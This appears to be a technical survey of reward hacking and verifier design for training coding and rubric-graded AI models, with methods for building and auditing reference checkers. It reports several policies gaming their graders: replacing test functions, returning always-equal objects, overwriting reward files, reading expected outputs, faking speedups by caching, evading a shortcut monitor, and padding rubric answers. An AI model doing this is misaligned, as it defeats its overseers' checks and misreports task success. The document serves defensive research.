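The team also tried to prevent hacking by comparing each output with the real tests and removing every hack from the training data. Only 0.9% of the resulting responses were hacks, so the final scores looked good. But attempts to replace the test function became more common during training, because correct solutions that contained such an attempt stayed in the data. To detect this, an experimenter has to record the attempts separately or put the trained policy back in an environment where exploiting the loophole is rewarded.

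## Would model judges or human reviewers be a better reference?

A language model or an experienced programmer can read code as well as run it, so either may notice that a program tampers with its own tests or contains a hard-coded answer. Both can also consider parts of a request that no test covers. This makes model judges a useful check on test suites, but training can exploit their weaknesses, and people are too slow to score a whole training run.

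### The case against any fixed verifier

In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen team (2026) makes a general case against relying on any one program. A verifier can only check a computable approximation of what a user intends a coding agent to do. Users can't specify everything in advance, because they often discover a requirement only when they see an output that breaks it. Training widens the gap between the approximation and the intention, since it reinforces any output that satisfies the approximation, including outputs that miss the intention. The team concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow" and that developers must keep rebuilding their verifiers.

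The team also cites Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. This adds less support than it seems to, because the theorem doesn't rule out an exact checker for a restricted task, such as adding decimals, or a checker like Dafny's, which rejects any program it can't prove correct.

The Qwen team compares verifiers on three measures. *Scalability* is whether they can produce verdicts cheaply enough for training. *Faithfulness* is how much of the user's intention the verdicts reflect. *Robustness* is whether the verdicts stay reliable on unusual or adversarial outputs and under optimisation. The team thinks most existing methods achieve only two of the three.

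| Verifier | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suites | Yes | No, they cover a thin layer of intent | Relatively |
| Model judges | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expert review | No | Yes | Yes |

These ratings are rough. Test suites are not very robust when a policy can replace the function that runs them, and the team's experiments do not test how robust experts are. The ratings also describe rewards, which need to be more scalable than a reference. The gold judge in *Rubric Dropout* cost 20 times as much as the training judge, but the experimenters could afford it because they used it only once every 20 training steps.

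### How training pressure reaches a held-out reference

Any reference that estimates what people want is an approximation and can have errors. But the policy has a direct incentive to find those errors only if the reference affects which outputs training reinforces. A fixed program can therefore remain useful as a reference long after it would have failed as a reward.

It also helps to keep the reference fixed, because if an experimenter makes it stricter halfway through training, the gold curve may fall even though the policy is no worse. The experimenter can still improve the reference later, provided they rescore the saved outputs from every stage with the new version.

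One of the Qwen team's experiments illustrates what happens when a measure is not held out. The team trained a model on software tasks with a test-based reward, and added a monitor that penalised shortcuts such as looking up the original fix online. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, the share of attempts that passed the tests using a shortcut was 0.6% with the monitor, compared with 28.6% without it. The share that passed without a shortcut was 60.5%, compared with 40.2%. The total pass rate was lower with the monitor, at 61.1% instead of 68.8%.

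This may be a large improvement, but the policy had learned to avoid penalties from the same monitor that counted the shortcuts. Any shortcut that the monitor could not recognise would have counted as clean. The team reduced this risk by adding new patterns to the monitor during training, but a second monitor kept out of training would have given better evidence.

Experimenters can also put optimisation pressure on a reference that is never used as a reward, for example by choosing the best of 50 saved versions of a policy by their reference scores. If all 50 get 40% of tasks right and the experimenter scores each on a separate set of 1,000 outputs, the highest score will, on average, be about 3.5 percentage points too high. Scoring the chosen version again on new outputs removes this error. It does not remove the error from a fault in the reference that benefits some versions more than others,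 because the selection favours those versions and the fault will affect the new outputs too.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a way to choose a version of the policy without using the reference. The policy writes answers with the scoring rubric in its prompt, and the method measures how much less likely the policy would have been to write them without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy absorbs the rubric. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 training steps of the reference score's peak. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it did not show when the reference score began to fall. The method would need adapting for code, where the reward usually comes from tests.

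Experimenters also use gold scores to choose between reward designs. *Rubric Dropout* tests a reward that ignores a random share of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that the policy cannot rely on any one of them. On medical questions, the team compared five shares, from 20% to 60%, by average gold score late in training. Dropping half of the criteria scored highest, at 30.1%, compared with 28.2% for the full rubric.

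Each of these settings had only one run. The team repeated the 50% setting with a smaller model, and the two runs scored 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for the full rubric. Two runs of the same design therefore differed by more than the gain that made 50% look best. Choosing the highest of several noisy gold scores tends to exaggerate the benefit of the chosen design. It also makes the gold judge part of the process that shapes the reward.

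Some exploits also pass the reference, even when nobody selects for ones that do. Beigi and colleagues' gold test suite rejected the object that compares as equal to anything, but a longer suite with comparisons vulnerable to this exploit would have accepted it.

Finally, a stronger policy can produce kinds of output that nobody has checked the reference on. The Qwen team built a judge that examines whole codebases, and compared its scores with each project's own test results. With the team's chosen prompt, 68 codebases scored at least 8, the passing score, and averaged 0.625 on the tests. Only five of these scored 10 or more, and they averaged 0.544. Five codebases are too few to show that the judge's top scores are misleading, but training would push outputs towards those scores, where there is hardly any evidence about the judge's accuracy.

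### Experiments with model judges as gold

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used a panel of three models from different companies as its reference: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. A 7-billion-parameter policy answered medical and science questions, and a single cheaper model, the training verifier, rewarded it for meeting the criteria in a rubric. In some runs the verifier was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel on 76% to 83% of criteria before training. In others it was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92%.

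With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply while the reference score improved much less and then levelled off. Every 25 steps, the experimenters took the criteria that the training verifier had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three reference judges rejected. On medical questions, this share grew from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the training reward and reference score rose together.

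A separate medical benchmark with physician-written criteria gave a similar result. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger verifier was still improving when training ended.

The study does not treat the panel's judgments as the truth, and another of its experiments shows why. The three judges compared medical answers from the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to answers from the original model. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained policy's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 points lower for conciseness.

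The judges were the same in both comparisons, so the difference comes from what they were asked to judge. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded correctness or the absence of faults. The training verifier and the reference used the same rubrics, so both credited the longer answers and the gap between their scores stayed small. When the study compared the panel with human experts on individual criteria, the panel did about as well as another expert. That comparison doesn't show which overall preference was right, but an answer that is less accurate and much longer is hard to call better.

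*Rubric Dropout* used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the gold judge and GPT-4o-mini as the proxy. In one medical run, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model with rewards based on the full rubric, and the gold score peaked near step 240. When they trained the same model on science questions, the gold score fell by 21.5 points from its peak of 67.5%, while the proxy score kept improving.

The team argues that a fixed bias in the gold judge could not cause such a fall, because it would shift the whole curve by the same amount. This is correct, but the team acknowledges that a judge whose errors change with the policy could still change the curve's shape. They therefore also examined the answers. Late in the science run, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one reached the length limit. This makes a real loss of quality a much more likely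 explanation for the fall than a change in the judge's errors.

### When judges make the same mistakes

Using judges from several companies helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges is wrong on 20% of outputs. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 10%. If they all misjudge the same outputs, the majority is still wrong on 20%.

Agreement between judges can't distinguish these cases. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the extreme example of two graders that pass everything and so always agree, whether or not the work is good. In a less extreme example, two graders both pass 85 of 100 items, both fail 5 and disagree on 10. They agree on 90%, but graders who passed the same share of items at random would agree on 82%.

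There is some evidence that judges share weaknesses. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B, but the types of error were nearly the same. Both models gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or covered the right topic without making the required claim. A reference panel may well have the same weaknesses to a lesser degree. The study counted a credit as wrong only when all three panel judges rejected it, so it missed any mistake that even one of them shared with the training verifier.

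A judge may also favour work that resembles its own. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that models preferred their own output to better work by people when the research group Epoch AI tested them on its staff's work. If a policy and its judge come from similar training, the judge could mistake a shared habit for quality. The risk is greater when the same model is used to train the proxy and as the gold standard, as GPT-4o was in the mathematics experiment by Huang and colleagues.

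Developers can also introduce shared errors when they tune a judge. The Qwen team wanted its codebase judge to cover requirements that tests miss, but it chose the judge's prompt by how well its scores matched test results. Over four versions of the prompt, the rate at which the judge picked the codebase with the best test score rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. Some changes were sensible, such as telling the judge not to repair the code it was grading. But the comparison counted it as an error whenever the judge correctly found a fault that the tests had missed, so tuning in this way makes the judge more like the test suite it is supposed to check.

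Without such tuning, a judge that reads code probably shares fewer errors with a test suite than a second test suite would. It can detect that a function always returns 1 even if none of the tests expects another answer. In the *EvilGenie* experiments, hidden tests added very little to model judges' ability to detect cheating. When the proxy is a learned model, tests probably share fewer errors with it than a judge would, because running the code exposes faults that a well-written explanation might hide from both the proxy and the judge. The best reference therefore depends on whether tests or a learned model supplied the reward.

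Judges are also more reliable when they can see what a program does. The Qwen team trained models to build web pages, using several kinds of judge to reward them. When judges saw only the source code and fixed screenshots, the models wrote longer and longer code to raise their scores. The model trained with a judge that saw recordings of the page in use did not do this, and it scored higher on test tasks.

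Averages from a judge can also be more reliable than its individual verdicts. In the same study, model judges that used a rubric ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But on 15,698 individual comparisons, they agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time, though ties probably explain part of this. An overoptimisation curve needs only averages, but two versions of one policy may be much more alike than eight different models, so a judge that ranks the models correctly could still get the curve wrong.

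### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Maintainers of open-source projects already judge code when they decide which changes to merge, and they expect more from a patch than passing tests. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by the evaluation group METR in which models with high benchmark scores often wrote patches that maintainers would not have accepted.

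FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, tries to measure whether a maintainer would merge a patch. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks and grading criteria for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blocking, so a patch that fails any of them scores zero.

In one task, a model had to create a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning in a program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so the patch would pass a test of the program's output. It fails the maintainer's criteria because if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text, the lines of a single warning will end up in different places.

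However, the maintainers only write the criteria. Tests, commands and a language model apply them to each patch. A model can also adapt the tests to the names used in a patch, so that a correct solution does not fail because it names a function differently. Automating the verdicts is much cheaper than human review but brings back the errors of model judges. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer errors than other benchmarks, but they describe this in one place as a reduction in false positives and in another as a reduction in all misclassifications.

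Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0, while Kimi K3 dropped from 44.2% to 17.7%. The gap between the two models grew from about 10 points to 28. The tasks also changed, so the stricter criteria may not account for all of the increase. Still, an experimenter's choice of which version to use as gold could greatly change the measured gap between two policies.

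Epoch AI goes further and grades the work by hand. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch holds models to the same standard on these tasks as it does its employees. In November 2026, Hong reported that none of six models met that standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

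This gap is not in itself evidence of overoptimisation. Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores may not match real work, and only the third is overoptimisation. Benchmarks often compare new models with older ones instead of with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them.

Grading successive versions of the same model would be more informative. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in October. If the two rounds are comparable, the newer Claude model gained 17 points and the newer OpenAI model gained none. Even then, the comparison would not show how much of the difference came from training on benchmarks.

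### What human review costs and misses

Human review takes a lot of time even when people only write the criteria. The first version of FrontierCode had 150 tasks, so at 40 hours each, the maintainers spent at least 6,000 hours on them. Reviewing the outputs would add many more. Suppose 40% of a policy's patches are acceptable and an experimenter wants to detect a fall of five percentage points at two standard errors. They would need about 770 patches from each version of the policy, so at half an hour per patch, each point on the curve would take about 385 hours.

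Ordinary users give feedback for free, but little of it is a clear verdict. The Qwen team collected more than half a million rounds of conversation between software engineers and a coding assistant, and used a model to classify the engineers' reactions. The model classified 76.6% as neutral, 20.0% as negative and 3.5% as positive. The team treats moving on to a new request as a sign of approval, but an engineer who moves on may not have found the bug yet.

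Reviewers also disagree about what matters. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that writing a rubric is subjective, because each maintainer decides which faults should block a merge and how much the others count. In the PatchDiff audit, the inspectors could not decide whether 51 of the 77 patches were correct.

People can be misled by appearances too. The Qwen team found that human evaluators tended to prefer web pages that looked impressive but did not work properly, and that a detailed rubric reduced this tendency. The evaluators were not necessarily experts, but the finding is a reason to doubt that human review is always robust. If a policy learned to make its pages look better without making them work, these evaluators might record an improvement.

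Expert review also misses bugs. Cognition often found subtle faults in the solutions that projects had originally adopted. The reference solution now differs from the original in 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, although solutions can change for other reasons, so this figure is not an error rate. In one case, an AI agent found a security vulnerability in a project's own code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers after a human review. A reference based only on the project's accepted code would have counted a patch with the same vulnerability as correct.

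## How would one build a reference verifier and check it?

Human reviewers are too slow to judge every output in a training run, but an experimenter can have a reference program score them all and ask reviewers to check a sample of its verdicts to estimate how often it is wrong. The program still has to be accurate, because the more errors it makes, the more outputs reviewers need to check.

Suppose one of the tasks in an experiment is to merge bookings for a meeting room. The function receives a list of start and end times. If one booking runs from 1 to 3 and another from 2 to 5, it should return a single busy period from 1 to 5. The training verifier has three tests:

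| Bookings | Expected busy periods |
|---|---|
| 1–3, 2–5 | 1–5 |
| 1–2, 4–6 | 1–2, 4–6 |
| none | none |

### Fixing the specification

The request leaves open whether bookings from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 5 should merge, and whether bookings can arrive out of order. It also leaves open whether the function can return each period as either a tuple or a list. In Python, a tuple and a list never compare as equal, even when they hold the same numbers.

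Almost any answers will do for an experiment, but the experimenter has to choose them before writing tests and give them to the policy. Otherwise the reference will reject reasonable programs, as the overspecified tests in SWE-bench do. We will specify that times are whole numbers, bookings can arrive in any order, touching bookings merge, the program returns the periods in chronological order, and either type is acceptable.

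Where a published standard exists, it can settle such questions for both the policy and the tests. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents a benchmark of 69 programming tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 changes to the same code. One task is to write an interpreter for successive versions of the Lua programming language. The agent receives the language's specification, and the tests include the official Lua test suites. Experienced engineers reviewed every task twice, the second time confirming that each graded behaviour was stated in the instructions or followed from the standard. Zeng, Liu and Lin still expect some ambiguous requirements and faulty tests to remain.

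### Writing the reference separately

Whoever writes the reference should work from the specification, without seeing the training tests or the solution behind them. It also helps if the reference uses a different method from most programmers, who would sort the bookings and merge neighbours. The reference can instead mark each unit of time as free or busy and then read off the busy stretches. This is slow when the times cover a long range, but it has no merging step, so it can't repeat a mistake that a programmer makes there.

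*Multi-step SWE* gives an example of what happens without this separation. An agent's program for laying out web pages passed every public test but gave some elements the wrong size. Only two public tests covered elements of that kind, compared with 22 hidden ones. Agents often wrote more tests of their own, but these followed the agent's reading of the specification, so they didn't catch misreadings. Runs that passed the same steps differed mainly in whether the agent checked its work against something independent, such as an outside test suite or the original program.

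### Trying correct programs

As in Rajan's repair loop, every test should first run on a known correct solution. One solution is not enough, because if it returns tuples, the test author may never notice that a simple comparison rejects a correct program that returns lists. We would want at least one solution for each return type, and one that marks off time instead of sorting.

We can get additional correct programs by rewriting the ones we have, as Xin did with mathematical answers. For example, we could rename variables or replace a loop with an equivalent one. The reference should accept all of these versions.

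A stricter reference can look better than it is if it fails to parse many outputs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Jaideep Ray ran 100 responses to arithmetic problems through two existing answer checkers. Math-Verify accepted 10 of the 60 responses that the study counted as wrong, all of which mentioned the right number without properly giving it as the final answer. A checker based on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60, but it could parse only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for Math-Verify. A third program, which checks structured commands to software tools, rejected all 80 wrong commands because it could not parse any of them. Experimenters should therefore count outputs that a checker cannot parse separately from those it parses and rejects.

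### Searching for wrong programs that pass

*Fuzzing* means giving a program large numbers of generated inputs to find ones it handles badly. When the program is a verifier, the inputs are candidate answers. Ray generated wrong answers of known kinds and gave each one to a deliberately faulty verifier and a stricter one. For code, the wrong answers included programs that stored the answers to the visible tests, printed the expected text instead of returning it, or failed on unusual inputs.

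The faulty code verifier accepted 56% of the wrong programs. Ray then added one check at a time to see which mattered. In that comparison, the false-positive rate started at 55%, fell to 26% when the verifier stopped accepting printed text, and reached zero when it ran hidden tests. For arithmetic, requiring a marked final answer cut the rate from 83% to 23%, and a tighter numerical tolerance cut it to zero.

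Ray planted the faults and designed the wrong answers that exposed them, so the more useful result is that those answers were easy to build on. When the search modified the ones the faulty verifier had accepted, the verifier also accepted every answer in the next round. A search that finds one wrong program should therefore keep modifying it, because the variants may reveal how large the gap is.

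In the booking task, a language model asked to write wrong programs might produce one that mishandles a booking that lies inside another. Given bookings of 1–6 and 2–4, this program returns 1–4. It passes all three training tests, so the reference needs a test for this case.

Ye and colleagues automated such a search for contest problems. To imitate programmers of different skill, they had models of different sizes write flawed solutions. They also had a model write generators for ordinary, extreme and complex inputs. Tests from the best generating model caught 93% of the flawed solutions. A policy in training may make other mistakes, so the search should also include its outputs. Such samples predicted where MBPP's tests would reward wrong code, and Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false positives.

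### Seeding small bugs

*Mutation testing* measures how well a test suite detects small errors. It starts from a correct program, makes many copies with one small change in each, and counts how many of these *mutants* the tests reject. Here is a correct solution to the booking task:

```python
def merge(bookings):
    periods = []
    for start, end in sorted(bookings):
        if periods:
            last_start, last_end = periods.pop()
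            if start <= last_end:
                start, end = last_start, max(last_end, end)
            else:
                periods.append((last_start, last_end))
        periods.append((start, end))
    return periods
```

Four possible mutants are:

| Change | Effect | Bookings that expose it |
|---|---|---|
| `<=` becomes `<` | Touching bookings stay separate | 1–3, 3–5 |
| `max(last_end, end)` becomes `end` | A booking inside another shortens it | 1–6, 2–4 |
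| `sorted` disappears | Earlier bookings can vanish | 4–6, 1–2 |
| `max(last_end, end)` becomes `max(end, last_end)` | None | None |

The three training tests run every line of the correct solution, but they accept all four mutants. Adding the three inputs in the table catches the first three. No test can catch the last one, because it behaves exactly like the original. Even a perfect suite would score only 75% here, so someone has to inspect the surviving mutants to find out which are harmless.

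*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference between running code and checking it. Its test suites for 224 contest problems ran an average of 96.7% of the lines but caught 86.1% of the mutants. Some of the missed mutants were harmless changes like the one above.

Mutants resemble slips more than misunderstandings. Someone who misreads the whole task may write a program that no small change to a correct program would produce, so a good mutation score gives little assurance that the tests would catch it.

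### Comparing independent programs

*Differential testing* means running two programs on the same inputs and investigating every disagreement. With times from 0 to 5, there are 15 possible bookings and 3,616 lists of up to three bookings, so a computer can compare the sorting program with the time-marking program on every list. If the programs disagree only when bookings touch, the programmers probably read the specification differently. If the programs always agree, any remaining bug must either affect both in the same way or appear only with longer lists or later times.

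The value of this agreement as evidence depends on whether separately written programs fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the project. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment.

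Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million new inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which they called the gold program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. The reported test statistic implies that two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs if the failures had been independent. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of these, eight programs failed at once.

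About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking only for an angle of zero, forgetting that it can also be 180 degrees. All the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. A fault shared by all 28 programs would have gone unnoticed, though Knight and Leveson thought such a fault very unlikely.

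Critics argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of these faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers answered that a NASA experiment with 20 programs had led to the same conclusion as theirs. They also cited a study in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. They found this plausible because people who write test data may make the same mistakes as the programmers. That possibility is perhaps the most worrying part of the debate for anyone building a reference out of tests.

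AI models share mistakes too. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake, which appeared in all three languages, was to compute the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. A few other failures occurred because the specification was ambiguous, and some agents followed a different reading from the one used in the gold program.

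Taking a majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131.

Nogueira and colleagues found that voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement it would have if the programs had failed independently, and only 27% when the same model wrote all three. Varying the prompt made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, where a reference most needs to be correct. An experimenter who wants a second implementation should therefore use a different model or a person, and preferably a different method, instead of rewording the prompt.

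### Keeping the policy's code away from the grader

Good tests are no use if the policy's code can change their result. Zeng, Liu and Lin treated every submitted program as potentially hostile and attacked their own graders before releasing the benchmark. Several attacks worked on early versions:

- A background process overwrote the file that recorded the reward. The graders now pass the score through a channel that the agent cannot write to.
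- A program opened the file of expected outputs and passed 62 of 133 tests. Submitted code now runs under a user account that cannot read the file.
- A program stored its results and returned them when an input was repeated, which made an encryption function appear 194 times faster. The reference solution achieved a speedup of 38 times. The grader now changes the inputs on every timed call.

The graders also rebuild each program from its source in a separate container, stop any process that the agent left running, and give no reward if fewer tests run than expected. The team tested each new defence on the reference solutions as well as on the attack, to check that it did not reject honest work. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which strengthening the graders of AI agents cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without changing how often the agents succeeded.

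For the booking task, the policy's function should run in its own process and return its answer as plain text. The reference can then parse the text and compare the numbers in a separate process. An object that counts as equal to anything, like the one in the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, would fail here because none of the policy's code is in the process that makes the comparison.

### Auditing what the reference still gets wrong

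These steps reduce errors but cannot show how many remain, especially after training has changed the policy's outputs. In the earlier example, with 1,000 outputs from before training and 1,000 from after, a reference that shares half of the training verifier's false positives accepts 430 outputs before training and 600 after, an apparent gain of 17 percentage points.

Each time, reviewers check 100 randomly chosen accepted outputs and 50 rejected ones, without knowing the reference's verdict or which policy wrote the output. Among the accepted outputs, they find 93 right before training and 58 right after. None of the rejected outputs is right on either occasion. If g is the share of outputs that the reference accepts, the estimated share of right outputs is

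g × (share right among accepted) + (1 − g) × (share right among rejected).

This gives 0.43 × 0.93 = 40.0% before training and 0.60 × 0.58 = 34.8% after, so the apparent gain is a loss of 5.2 points.

The checks are a sample, so the estimate has a margin of error. If n accepted outputs are checked and a share r of them is right, the standard error of each estimate is g√(r(1 − r)/n), or 1.1 points before training and 3.0 after. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 3.2 points, so the 95% margin is about 6.2 points. The audit doesn't establish that the policy got worse, but it rules out a gain of 17 points. If 400 accepted outputs were checked each time and the proportions stayed the same, the margin would be about 3.1 points.

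Those margins cover only the reviewers' sample. The 1,000 outputs are also a sample of what each policy could produce, and allowing for this raises the margins to about 7.0 and 4.6 points. A fall of 5.2 points would still be barely detectable with 400 checks.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the trained policy, because the reference accepts more of its outputs and the reviewers are more evenly divided on them. Moving some checks to that policy, so that 54 cover outputs from before training and 146 cover outputs from after, would shrink the 6.2-point margin to about 5.6 points.

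The reference may still reject some correct outputs, even though a sample of 50 rejected outputs contained none. If 5.8% of the rejected outputs were correct, a sample of 50 would still contain none about one time in twenty. As many as 33 of the 570 outputs rejected before training could therefore be correct, and 23 of the 400 rejected after. If all the wrongly rejected outputs came after training, the fall would shrink from 5.2 points to 2.9. If they all came before, it would grow to 8.5. The fall could easily shrink in this way if training led the policy to write correct code in a style the reference cannot handle.

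At half an hour per output, the 150 checks at each stage would take 75 hours. Assuming that the reference rejects no correct outputs, reviewers working without it would have to judge about 360 random outputs at each stage to get the same precision. The reference therefore saves more than half of the work, even though it misjudges a quarter of the trained policy's outputs.

The rate at which the reviewers agreed with the reference is a poor summary of the audit. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge that accepts most answers can have high accuracy when most answers are right. If 90% of outputs are right, a program that accepts everything agrees with the reviewers 90% of the time and detects no errors. The audit also takes the reviewers' judgements as the truth, so any fault they overlook stays in the estimate.

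### Prediction-powered inference

The audit is a case of a more general method called *prediction-powered inference*, which combines many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the average prediction and subtract the average error found in the measured cases. Here a prediction is the reference's verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and a measurement is a reviewer's judgement on the same scale:

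estimate = average verdict on all outputs − average of (verdict − judgement) on checked outputs.

Suppose reviewers check 100 outputs drawn at random from the 1,000 produced after training. The reference accepted 60 of the 100 and rejected 40. The reviewers agree with every rejection but find 25 of the accepted outputs wrong. The reference's average error is 25 points, so the estimated share of correct outputs is 60% − 25% = 35%.

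The checked outputs only have to be a random sample of the outputs whose average we want. We don't need to know why the reference made those errors, or assume that it made them equally often before training. This is a major advantage over correcting the score with error rates measured on an earlier policy.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared several ways of combining the two kinds of data. They proved that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction that epidemiologists use, even when both rely on the same checks. The most precise method treats accepted and rejected outputs separately, as in our first formula. All the methods in the table below give 35% for the sample of 100, but their 95% margins differ:

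| Method | Margin, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reviewers' judgements alone | 9.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 13.4 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 9.0 |
| Accepted and rejected outputs treated separately | 7.7 |

The plain method barely improves on the reviewers alone because the reference makes so many errors. With an even worse reference, it would do worse than the reviewers alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by giving predictions less weight when they are less accurate. For pass/fail verdicts, Chen and colleagues show that the estimate with the best weight is as precise as one that treats accepted and rejected outputs separately.

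It is easy to spoil such an audit by using the reviewers' findings to repair the reference and then estimating its remaining errors from the same checked outputs. The reference will look too accurate because the repair fixed its mistakes on those outputs. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the method is valid only if the predictions are independent of the data used for the estimate. After a repair, the reviewers need to check a fresh sample of outputs.

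Calculating the number of checks in advance also helps. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for this and notes that researchers who treat predictions as trusted measurements will plan studies that are too small.

### What a study should report

Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Two audits are probably too few to measure a curve of overoptimisation, because they will show no change if correctness rises and then falls back to where it began. A better plan is to add at least one audit near the highest reference score and another where the training reward begins to diverge from the reference score. An audit made only before training, like the one in the access-control study, can help forecast failures but cannot measure errors that appear later.

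A study should also estimate how many of the training verifier's false positives the reference shares. In our example, the training verifier accepts 850 outputs after training, and the reference accepts 600 of them. The reviewers found that 42% of their sample from those 600 were wrong, which suggests about 252 shared false positives. If the 250 that the reference rejects are all wrong too, the reference shares about half of the training verifier's false positives, with a 95% range of roughly 44% to 55%.

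Third, the experimenters should report how much the reference's score guided their choices. They should say how many reward designs, settings and saved versions of the policy they used the score to compare, and whether they changed any tests after seeing the trained policy's outputs. If they used the score to choose a version, they should audit that version on new outputs. They should also publish the outputs from each stage, with both programs' verdicts and the reviewers' judgements, so that others can rescore the run with a better reference.
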